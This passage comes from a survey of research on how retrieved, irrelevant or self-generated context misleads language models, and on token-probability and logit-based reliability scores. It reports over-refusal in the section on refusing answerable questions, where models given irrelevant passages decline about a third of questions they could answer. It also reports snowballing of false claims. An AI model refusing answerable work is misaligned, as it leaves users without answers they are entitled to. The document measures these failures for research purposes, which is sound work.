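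| True but out of scope | The rate on January 1, 1998 was \$5.15 | Right value for another date |

Both misleading passages point to \$5.15, which the researchers call the lure. Other questions change the place or the entity instead of the date.

Six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered every question with and without these contexts. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters. To measure how often context spoiled a right answer, Wang and colleagues counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly without context, which was 388 to 512 of the 959 questions, depending on the model. The table gives averages over the six models. The rows with a correct passage average the results for both orders of the passages and exclude the few questions that a model got wrong with the correct passage alone.

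| Context | Right answer | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| True but out of scope | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False, plus correct | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| Out of scope, plus correct | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

When given a false passage, the models usually chose the answer it supported. They seldom abstained, even though "Insufficient information" was always an option. The true but irrelevant fact misled them less often, but it still led them to the wrong answer on nearly three in ten questions. A filter that checked whether each sentence in the context was true would not catch these irrelevant facts.

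OLMo-2-13B raises the second figure because it chose the lure on 72.8% of questions with an out-of-scope passage, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the errors caused by out-of-scope passages. These two passages don't contradict each other, because Nebraska's minimum wage was \$4.25 on one date and \$5.15 on the other. A false passage gives a different value for the same date as the correct one, so the model must choose between them.

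The main figures probably overstate how often context overrides solid knowledge, because a model can pick the right option by luck, and a lucky answer is easy to change. Wang and colleagues checked this on 200 questions by putting the options in three different orders. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original order, it answered only 62% correctly in all three. On these, the average lure rate was still 57.9% with a false passage and 17.6% with an out-of-scope one.

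The subject of the question mattered even more. The models answered with the lure on 98% to 99% of questions when the false passages were about minimum wages, but on only 37% when they were about facts that depend on location, such as who holds an office in a given country. A single score for a model's susceptibility to misleading context would hide most of this variation.

### The order of the passages

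The models chose the lure on 3.9% of questions when the correct passage came before the false one, and on 38.1% when the false passage came first. The effect was strongest in Qwen3-14B, whose rate rose from 0.4% to 51.5% on the same questions and passages.

Wang and colleagues put the passages after the question, so the first passage was also the one closest to it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether models favor the passage they read first or the one nearest the question. A test with the question at the end would help separate these explanations, since the first passage would then be the farthest from the question.

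Someone testing a detector should try the passages in more than one order. A test that always put the correct passage first would produce few misled answers, and might give the impression that retrieving more passages had solved the problem. Search systems often list passages by relevance, so a false passage on exactly the right subject could easily come first.

### Noticing the mismatch and still choosing the lure

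The errors with out-of-scope passages may have occurred because the models didn't notice the different date, place or entity. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking the models, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the question. On a sample of 200 questions, the models rejected 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, although each passage stated its scope.

Among the sampled questions that the models had answered correctly unaided, they did choose the lure less often when they had judged the passage inapplicable (20.3% of cases) than when they had judged it applicable (66.1%). OLMo-2-13B again accounts for much of the 20.3%. Without it, the average is about 12%.

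Because the models judged and answered in separate requests, Wang and colleagues can't say whether a model detected the mismatch while it was answering. A system could have the model judge each passage first and drop those it rejects, but it would keep more than a third of the out-of-scope passages and nearly all the false ones. The models judged 96% of the false passages applicable, correctly, because a passage can make a false claim about 1997 and still apply to a question about 1997.

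Wang and colleagues also tried a caution instruction, in which they told the models to use only passages that applied to the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. Each cell below gives the rate before and after adding this instruction.

| Context | Right answer | Lure | Abstained |
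|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| False | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| False, plus correct | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |
| Correct | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

For every 100 questions with an out-of-scope passage, the instruction prevented about 14 wrong answers but also about 50 right ones. When the model was given both a false and a correct passage, the instruction prevented 8 wrong answers and 35 right ones. A drop in confident errors can therefore look like better judgment when the model has mostly stopped answering.

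Some of this loss was inevitable because the instruction forbade outside knowledge, which the models had used to answer these questions correctly. When the only passage was false, following the instruction meant giving the wrong answer, because the passage was applicable and nothing in the prompt contradicted it. A milder instruction might do better, and one that let models use parametric knowledge to question a passage would be worth testing. But urging caution may also reduce accuracy more generally. In the last row, accuracy fell by seven percentage points even though the only passage was correct, and most of the new errors were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

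### Passages that don't contain the answer

Often a search returns passages that support no answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Youchao Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how such passages affect a model's confidence. They gave Llama models the English questions from RGB, a question set for testing retrieval systems, and gave Qwen models the Chinese ones. The irrelevant passages resembled the question in wording and meaning but did not help answer it.

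For each question, they sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.5 and took the most common one. Their simplest confidence score was the share of samples that gave that answer, so 12 matching answers out of 16 gave a confidence of 0.75. They also asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

| Passages in the prompt | English, agreement | Chinese, agreement | English, stated confidence |
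|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.445 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.139 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.208 |
| 5 supporting, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.042 |

On the English questions, ten irrelevant passages made agreement a less reliable sign of correctness, while including one supporting passage among them made it far more reliable. With the supporting passage present, increasing the number of irrelevant passages from nine to nineteen made little difference, evidently because the models could still find the supporting one.

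In the other columns, irrelevant passages barely changed the Chinese score, and stated confidence on the English questions was much better calibrated with them than with no context. The last column uses one of four ways in which Youchao Zhou and colleagues asked the model for its confidence, and the other three gave different patterns. Whether irrelevant context harms calibration therefore depends on which score is used.

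A model with a supporting passage gets nearly every answer right, so it can get a very low Brier score by being highly confident every time. If 97% of its answers were right and all 16 samples always agreed, the score would be 0.03, even though the confidence could not pick out a single error. The fall from 0.127 to 0.026 shows that confidence and accuracy were both high, but it gives little evidence of whether agreement would catch the few wrong answers.

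Stated confidence can also rise without good reason when the correct passage is present. *NOVA* (2026) added irrelevant passages to a correct one and found that the models' average stated confidence rose, apparently because there was more text. When the added passages contradicted the correct one, confidence barely changed, although the contradiction gave reason for doubt.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

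These Brier scores leave out refusals, and irrelevant passages caused a lot of them. Youchao Zhou and colleagues first tested which questions a model could answer reliably without context. They then counted how often it refused those questions, which they call over-refusal. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | No context | 10 irrelevant | 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, of all questions | 2.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
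| Refused, of questions it should be able to answer | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Right, of the answers it gave | 41.1% | 16.8% | 86.3% |

With ten irrelevant passages, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have been able to answer. The reported figures imply that it refused about 37% of the other questions, almost the same rate, so refusal was almost unrelated to whether the model had the answer in its weights. The model refused more often, but the share of its answers that were right still fell from 41.1% to 16.8%.

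Without context, Qwen2.5-7B rarely refused to answer, and it refused only questions it couldn't answer reliably. When the prompt contained poor passages, its refusals mostly reflected the passages, so "I don't know" was not a dependable sign of missing knowledge in that setting.

Training can make this behavior better or worse. Youchao Zhou and colleagues tried R-tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. With ten irrelevant passages, over-refusal rose from 35.5% to 67.8%. They also trained a model with irrelevant passages in the prompt, teaching it to give the right answer if it knew it and to refuse if it didn't. This cut over-refusal to 27.0% and raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 11% to 33%.

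When given a supporting passage, that second model answered only about 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for the untrained model. It did worse because it had learned to refuse questions outside its parametric knowledge, even when the passage contained the answer.

Better refusals and better calibration didn't go together either. In the test with ten irrelevant passages, a model trained to give the right answer regardless of the passages had the lowest overall Brier score, 0.189, even though it never refused a question. The untrained model scored 0.325.

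### A rule for deciding when to answer

Since refusals were such a poor guide, Youchao Zhou and colleagues tried to decide from the uncertainty of the answers instead. A simple rule would refuse whenever uncertainty with the passages exceeds a threshold. Their own rule also uses the answers that the model gives without passages:

1. Sample answers without the passages and measure their uncertainty, $U_{\text{LLM}}$.
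2. Sample answers with the passages and measure their uncertainty, $U_{\text{RALM}}$ (a RALM is a retrieval-augmented language model).
3. Compute the change, $\Delta U = U_{\text{RALM}} - U_{\text{LLM}}$.
4. Use thresholds on $U_{\text{LLM}}$ and $\Delta U$ to decide whether the model can answer from its parametric knowledge, can answer with the help of the passages, or can do neither.
5. Only in the last case, apply a further threshold to decide whether to refuse.

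They chose the thresholds by trying many values on a separate set of questions. The next table compares the two rules when all ten passages are irrelevant. A good outcome is either a right answer or a refusal to answer a question the model couldn't answer reliably.

| Model | Rule | Good outcomes | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Single threshold | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| Untrained | Two stages | 52.3% | 28.2% |
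| Trained with irrelevant passages | Single threshold | 67.3% | 46.2% |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | Two stages | 72.9% | 17.6% |

The two-stage rule did better in both respects. For the untrained model, it avoided most of the over-refusals that a single threshold would have caused, but it required sampling a second set of answers.

This was a favorable test, however, because the passages never helped, so ignoring them was always the best policy. Misleading context would be harder, because false passages often lowered the model's uncertainty in the experiment by Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla, as supporting passages do. Both kinds would then give a negative $\Delta U$, and no threshold on it could separate passages that corrected the answer from those that made it wrong.

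## When the model's own earlier answers are the context

Misleading context doesn't always come from a search tool or a user. A model also writes some itself, because every token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

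The probability of each token depends on everything the model has written so far, true or false. Suppose someone asks whether 10,733 is prime, which it is, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45. If it picks "No", a factorization is likely to follow, because people who say that a number isn't prime usually go on to name its factors. The model may then give every digit of a false factorization a high probability. Only the first token's probability would reflect the uncertainty, and a score that averages over the whole answer could easily hide it.

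### Snowballing

Muru Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of 500 yes/no questions to provoke this kind of error:

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Always yes | Factors |
| Did any US senator from this state attend this college? | Always no | A senator |
| Do these twelve flights connect two given cities? | Always no | A flight |

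Researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%. The researchers then took the false claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had written that 10,733 was 3 × 3,577, but when asked separately whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

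So the models often had the knowledge to reject a claim they had just made. The percentages probably overstate this ability somewhat, because the correct answer to any question about a false claim was "no", and a model biased toward "no" would also have scored well. The experiment didn't measure whether the models would accept true claims, which a detector must also do.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Many of the original errors evidently occurred because the models answered before working through the question. But an early mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more errors, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

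### Whose mistake it appears to be

The new session removed the earlier answer and also stopped presenting the claim as the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether it matters who made the claim by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In one example, when the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model explained that the answer was 2, but when the error was in its own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

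Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{model's error})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{user's error})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors attributed to the user but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its recovery rate is 65% lower, and that drop is its blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason in writing before they answer. Models trained to reason first had little or none.

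Ownership may not be the whole explanation, since the model starts a new reply in one condition and continues an old one in the other. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two factors. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, presumably because "Wait" often precedes a correction in training text. The test sets contain only errors, so they don't show how "Wait" affects correct answers.

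Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own real errors but attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The rates in the snowballing experiments were much higher, at 67% and 87%, probably because Muru Zhang and colleagues picked out the false claim and asked about it directly. Earlier studies that Tsui reviews likewise found that models give poor feedback on their own work without the right answers, and attributed this to trouble detecting and locating the errors.

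A visible earlier answer also changes the model's confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice from a fictional second model.

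Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When Gemma received no advice, there was no reason for its confidence in the first answer to change. The researchers computed this confidence from the logits. On average, it stayed at the right level when "xx" replaced the answer but was about 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

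Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see wasn't just copying. When the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one on an easy task about even numbers, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. The tendency also disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. When using output probabilities as a reliability score, it is therefore better to record them before the model sees its own answer again.

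### False claims in long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and it's less obvious that one false claim should lead to another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of claims were accurate, but in 500-word ones this fell to 90.5%. To test whether early errors caused the drop, the researchers falsified the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue.

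The second sentence was 91.5% accurate after a false opening and 92.0% after the original one. Over all the later sentences, accuracy was slightly higher after the false opening. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model mostly ran out of facts it knew well. This doesn't contradict the snowballing experiments, because a model that gives a wrong birthday has little else to invent, whereas one that wrongly says a number isn't prime needs a false factor to support its answer.

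Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing is much more important than this, and that it gets worse with size. He tested Qwen3, OLMo and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each long answer, a Claude model with web search picked out the factual claims and checked them, and a claim counted as false if the search didn't support it. The next table covers Qwen3 answers that contained both true and false claims:

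| Model | Next claim false, after a true one | Next claim false, after a false one | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises steadily with model size, but the difference hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upward. The ratio keeps growing because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim, which shrinks the denominator.

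The same problem affects his statement that "Bigger language models are less reliable". On one set of prompts, the share of false claims rose from the start to the end of an answer by a relative 14% or so for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest. But those increases would take the smallest model from 63% to roughly 72% and the largest from 11% to roughly 28%, so the largest was far more accurate throughout.

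The table also does not establish that one error causes the next. Suppose a model gets 20% of claims wrong on an easy topic and 60% on a hard one, and no claim influences another. If both topics contribute the same number of claims, a claim is false 50% of the time after a false one and 33% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.5 that comes entirely from topic difficulty.

Chakrabarti tried to control for this by leaving out answers that were entirely true or entirely false. The ratios had been between 1.28 and 2.85, and this reduced them to those in the table. But both topics in the example would usually produce mixed answers, which his filter would not remove.

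He also tested whether semantic entropy catches the later errors. For each false claim, he took 25 other answers to the same prompt, grouped them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and computed the entropy over those groups. On average, the entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another than for the first false claim in an answer. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later errors also outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one.

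A low score may mean only that the other answers never mentioned the claim. If 24 of the 25 answers take no position and one contradicts it, the entropy is 0.17, almost exactly the Qwen3-8B average. Minor details late in an answer could easily get such scores. The low scores don't show that the model had become surer of its mistakes, because the 25 answers were new and didn't contain the earlier error.

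The comparison also covers only false claims. If semantic entropy falls for true claims late in an answer too, it might still distinguish true claims from false ones as well as it does earlier in the answer.

### Measuring error against a stronger model

To explain why errors follow one another, Chakrabarti compares each model $M$ with a stronger one, $O$. Their disagreement about a possible next token $x$ is

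$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$$

which is positive if $M$ gives the token a higher probability than $O$ does. Averaged over the tokens that $M$ might pick, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\big(H(p_M,p_O)-H(p_M)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The bracket contains the average disagreement, which includes $H(p_M)$, the entropy of $M$'s own probabilities. This entropy is high when $M$ is unsure what to write. The variance measures how much the disagreement differs between tokens. Chakrabarti calls this variance "risk" and argues that the model's own probabilities can't reveal it.

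For example, let $M$ give two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while $O$ gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The disagreements are 0.69 and −1.10, their average is 0.33 and their variance is 0.51. If $O$ had given the same probabilities as $M$, the average and the variance would both be zero. The entropy of $M$ is 0.50 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

That is true by definition of anything that depends on a second model, including the average disagreement. $M$'s probabilities may still help predict risk, since entropy and risk rose together at the start of the first false claim.

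Chakrabarti reports that after an error, the rise in entropy halved in less than one token, while the rise in risk took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. But in a related experiment his models made about eight claims in 256 tokens, roughly one every 30, so most of the extra risk would have gone before the next claim. In Qwen3-8B, both measures eventually settled about 10% above their level before the error.

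He also intervened while the models were writing. Where $M$ and $O$ diverged sharply, he changed $M$'s probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement fixed. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Increasing the variance did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so an arbitrary disturbance probably would not have worked. However, the method uses information from $O$ about every candidate token, which may account for some of the improvement. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and he describes the result as an upper limit.

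In a second version, he intervened only between two false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence, because he had selected answers in which the second claim was false, and resampling without the intervention would make some of those claims true by chance. In the table above, half of Qwen3-8B's claims after a false one were false, so resampling alone might "prevent" about half, more than the 33% to 39% his intervention prevented for that model.

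The stronger model is a doubtful standard of truth. Qwen3-14B, which served as $O$ for several of these measurements, had 31% of its own claims rejected on the same prompts. The measured error is small when both models have learned the same misconception, because they agree, and a true answer from $M$ looks like an error when it relies on a fact that $O$ hasn't learned.

Chakrabarti repeated the timing analysis with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from another family, and entropy again subsided fastest, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of Qwen3. But a score based on the gap between the models separated false from true text with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.71. The score also can't be computed for the strongest model available, because there is no $O$ to compare it with.

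### Repeating an answer on purpose

If text in the prompt can make a model more likely to give a particular answer, the size of the increase may show how confident the model was in its original answer. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) uses this idea in a method called iterative prompting, which repeats a candidate answer in the prompt and measures how much that answer's probability rises.

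The purpose is to separate missing knowledge from the harmless variety of a question with several right answers. Sampling alone can confuse them. A model asked to name a noble gas may alternate between argon and neon because both are right, while a model asked for a drug target may alternate because it is guessing. These invented numbers show how repetition could distinguish the cases:

| Question | Repeated answer | Probability before | Probability after |
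|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? | Alfred Russel Wallace | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Name a noble gas | Argon | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | KRAS G12D | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The drug answer rises by 0.40 and the others barely move. Using ratios would give a different result, because Wallace's probability has tripled while that of KRAS G12D hasn't even doubled. A better summary is mutual information, which gives little weight to answers that the model would rarely produce:

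$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a)\,P(b\mid a)\log\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the repeated answer and $b$ is the model's next answer. Suppose the model gives KRAS G12D and the right answer, KRAS G12C, a probability of 0.5 each, and repeating either one raises its probability to 0.90. The mutual information is then $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if repetition didn't change the probabilities.

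A large rise indicates that the model's weights don't settle the question. It doesn't show that the repeated answer is wrong, because the right answer rises just as much in this example. The test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to abstain than for choosing between answers.

A test that looks for a rise in an answer's probability fails when the model firmly holds a misconception. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 can rise by at most 0.03, so it looks like solid knowledge. The same happens if a false passage in the prompt has already pushed the wrong answer's probability close to 1.

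The opposite failure occurs if the model tends to copy whatever it sees several times. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the effect of repeated wrong answers to a stronger association between the context and the false output, which doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the right answer. A sensible control would be to repeat wrong answers to questions the model answers reliably and measure how much the probability of those wrong answers rises.

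### Conversations and agents

In a long conversation or a multi-step agent task, a model's earlier errors can stay in the prompt for a long time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total.

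The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new turn as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly after a long history without errors, but they too did worse after one with errors.

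Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason first, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. They report the same effect in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop. They measured accuracy but not confidence, so it is unclear whether a reliability score would have flagged the extra errors.

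An agent can also perform each step well but lose track of its overall progress. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of text harmed a counter that the model kept updating far more than it harmed the model's work on individual steps. A detector for agents should therefore check the values the model carries forward as well as its latest output.

Caiqi Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, measured models' confidence as a conversation grew. Models had to guess a city from a series of hints. In some trials the researchers replaced the latest hint with an exchange that added no information, in which one side asked whether this was a valid hint and the other said yes. They compared P(True) with P(Sufficient), their own score for whether the hints so far leave only one possible answer.

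| Score and model | Before | After empty exchange | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| P(True), Qwen2.5-72B | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| P(True), Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| P(Sufficient), Llama 3.1 70B | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| P(Sufficient), Qwen2.5-72B | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the empty exchange raised P(True) slightly more than a real hint did, although the model guessed the right city only about 15% of the time over the whole game. P(Sufficient) worked much better in Llama 3.1 70B, but in Qwen2.5-72B it fell after a real hint as well as after the empty exchange.

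These conversations contained only accurate hints and filler, with none of the model's own wrong guesses, so they test the effect of extra turns, not earlier errors. That may also be why Caiqi Zhang and colleagues found almost the same accuracy when they gave all the hints in one summary. But Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models that go wrong in a conversation don't recover.

A test that combined planted errors with confidence scores would need to report results for each turn separately, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, underconfidence in the early turns could cancel out overconfidence in the later ones, and the average would look well calibrated.

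## Scores from token probabilities and from repeated answers

The cheapest reliability score uses probabilities that the model has already computed while writing. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the mean log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each term is negative or zero, so a mean close to zero indicates that the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to minus this mean. Perplexity ranks answers in the reverse order, so it separates right answers from wrong equally well.

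Dividing by $T$ is a compromise. Without it, every extra token lowers the score and long answers look unreliable. With it, predictable words can hide a guess. Three invented answers show both problems:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one token | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Wrong, ten tokens | 0.30 for a guessed year, 0.98 for each of the rest | −1.39 | −0.14 |
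| Right, thirty tokens | 0.95 each | −1.54 | −0.05 |

Averaging the log-probabilities ranks the wrong answer above the right one-token answer, because nine predictable tokens surround the guessed year. Summing them avoids that mistake but ranks the wrong answer above the right thirty-token answer. Farquhar and colleagues also use the average, which they say has had some empirical success, though they concede it has little theoretical justification.

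Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. A first token with a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 whether the alternative was another phrasing of the same answer ("It was" instead of "Charles") or a different person (Alfred Russel Wallace instead of Charles Darwin).

### Treating logits as evidence

In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a similar ambiguity. A token's probability can be low because the model has several good answers, and it can be high even though the model may know very little. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a US president, its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been right. A question about the future of the universe produced a much higher probability, apparently because the model had learned only one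 hypothesis.

Their method, LogTokU, tries to separate these cases by treating logits as amounts of evidence. It takes the $K$ highest logits for a token, $a_1,\dots,a_K$, with total $a_0$, and uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and it narrows as its parameters grow. Two uncertainties follow:

$$\text{AU}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{a_0}\big(\psi(a_k+1)-\psi(a_0+1)\big)\qquad \text{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

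Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when the evidence is spread evenly over the candidates, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when there is little evidence in total.

Ma and colleagues interpret high aleatoric uncertainty (AU) with low epistemic uncertainty (EU) as a sign that the model has learned more than one answer, for example when many other words could replace a comma. They treat a token as unreliable only if both uncertainties are high, and compute its reliability as $1/(\text{AU}\cdot\text{EU})$. They score the whole answer by averaging over its least reliable tokens, so predictable words can't raise the score of an answer that contains a guess, as they do with the mean log-probability.

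The president example shows how these formulas score answers when the prompt contains a false claim. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla list five logits for the first token of each answer. With no context, the logits add up to 107.15, so EU is 5/(107.15 + 5), or about 0.045.

| Context | First token | Sum of logits | AU | EU | 1/(AU·EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Joe" | 107.15 | 1.48 | 0.045 | 15.2 |
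| False claim about Oliver Trump | "Ol" | 144.65 | 1.50 | 0.033 | 20.0 |
| Neutral hint | "I" | 93.46 | 1.56 | 0.051 | 12.6 |

Epistemic uncertainty is lowest for the made-up president, "Oliver Trump", and highest for "I don't know", so LogTokU would rate the made-up president as the most reliable of the three answers. The fifth logit in each list is so far below the fourth that the lists probably skip some tokens, but replacing it with any value up to the fourth would not change how the three answers rank by epistemic uncertainty.

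All three values in the AU column are close to the maximum for five candidates, about 1.61, even though softmax gives "Ol" a probability of over 99.99%. This happens because AU uses each logit's share of the total. The logit for "Ol" is 45.28, only 31% of the total of 144.65, but softmax uses exponentials, which turn a lead of 13 into near certainty. In this example, AU hardly reflects how strongly the model favors one token, and EU accounts for nearly all the difference between the three cases.

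### The same probabilities from different logits

EU has a more basic problem. Any logit $z_k$ is the log of the token's probability plus a number that is the same for every token:

$$z_k=\log p_k+c,\qquad c=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit changes EU but not the probabilities. If every logit for the neutral hint rose by 10, EU would fall from 0.051 to 0.034, almost the value for "Oliver Trump", but the model would still write the same text with the same probabilities.

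Other researchers discard $c$ for this reason. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) notes that models can have very different logits even when their predictions agree, and normalizes the logits before using them. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) also removes the shared constant $c$ before comparing a model's logits at successive steps. However, a score computed only from softmax probabilities can't depend on $c$, as *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) proves, so it would lose any information about knowledge that $c$ did carry.

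Ma and colleagues anticipate the objection but argue that training constrains the size of the logits. To show this, they rewrite the usual training loss as a loss from evidence-based learning plus further terms, and they interpret those terms as the constraint.

The rewriting is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If $c$ changes, the terms change by amounts that cancel, because the loss depends only on probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits also sums to zero, so the loss never directly pushes all the logits up or down together.

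In practice, $c$ might still be informative. A model computes all its logits from one hidden state, and their overall level could come to reflect how familiar the text is. But this would have to be checked for each model, because adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix would change the LogTokU scores without changing the text the model generates.

The test results are mixed. On TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 for LogTokU across six Llama models, and 0.64 to 0.73 for the entropy of the token probabilities. They also used EU to decide when a model should give a tweet a second emotion label. For Llama 2 13B this scored 86.2%, against 74.9% when entropy made the decision, so EU seems to help where a question has several right answers. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla got much less consistent results with other models:

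| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | Mean log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Fanar1-9b | LogTokU | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LogTokU | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.565 |
| Gemma3-12B | Mean log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma3-12B | LogTokU | 0.790 | 0.611 | 0.791 |

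LogTokU did better than the mean log-probability in three of the nine comparisons, and their averages are almost equal (0.674 and 0.685, respectively). For Gemma3-12B, LogTokU was far better on TruthfulQA and far worse on trivia. Someone choosing between the two scores would have to test both on their own model and questions. Measuring the AUROC of $c$ alone would test more directly whether the level of the logits adds anything.

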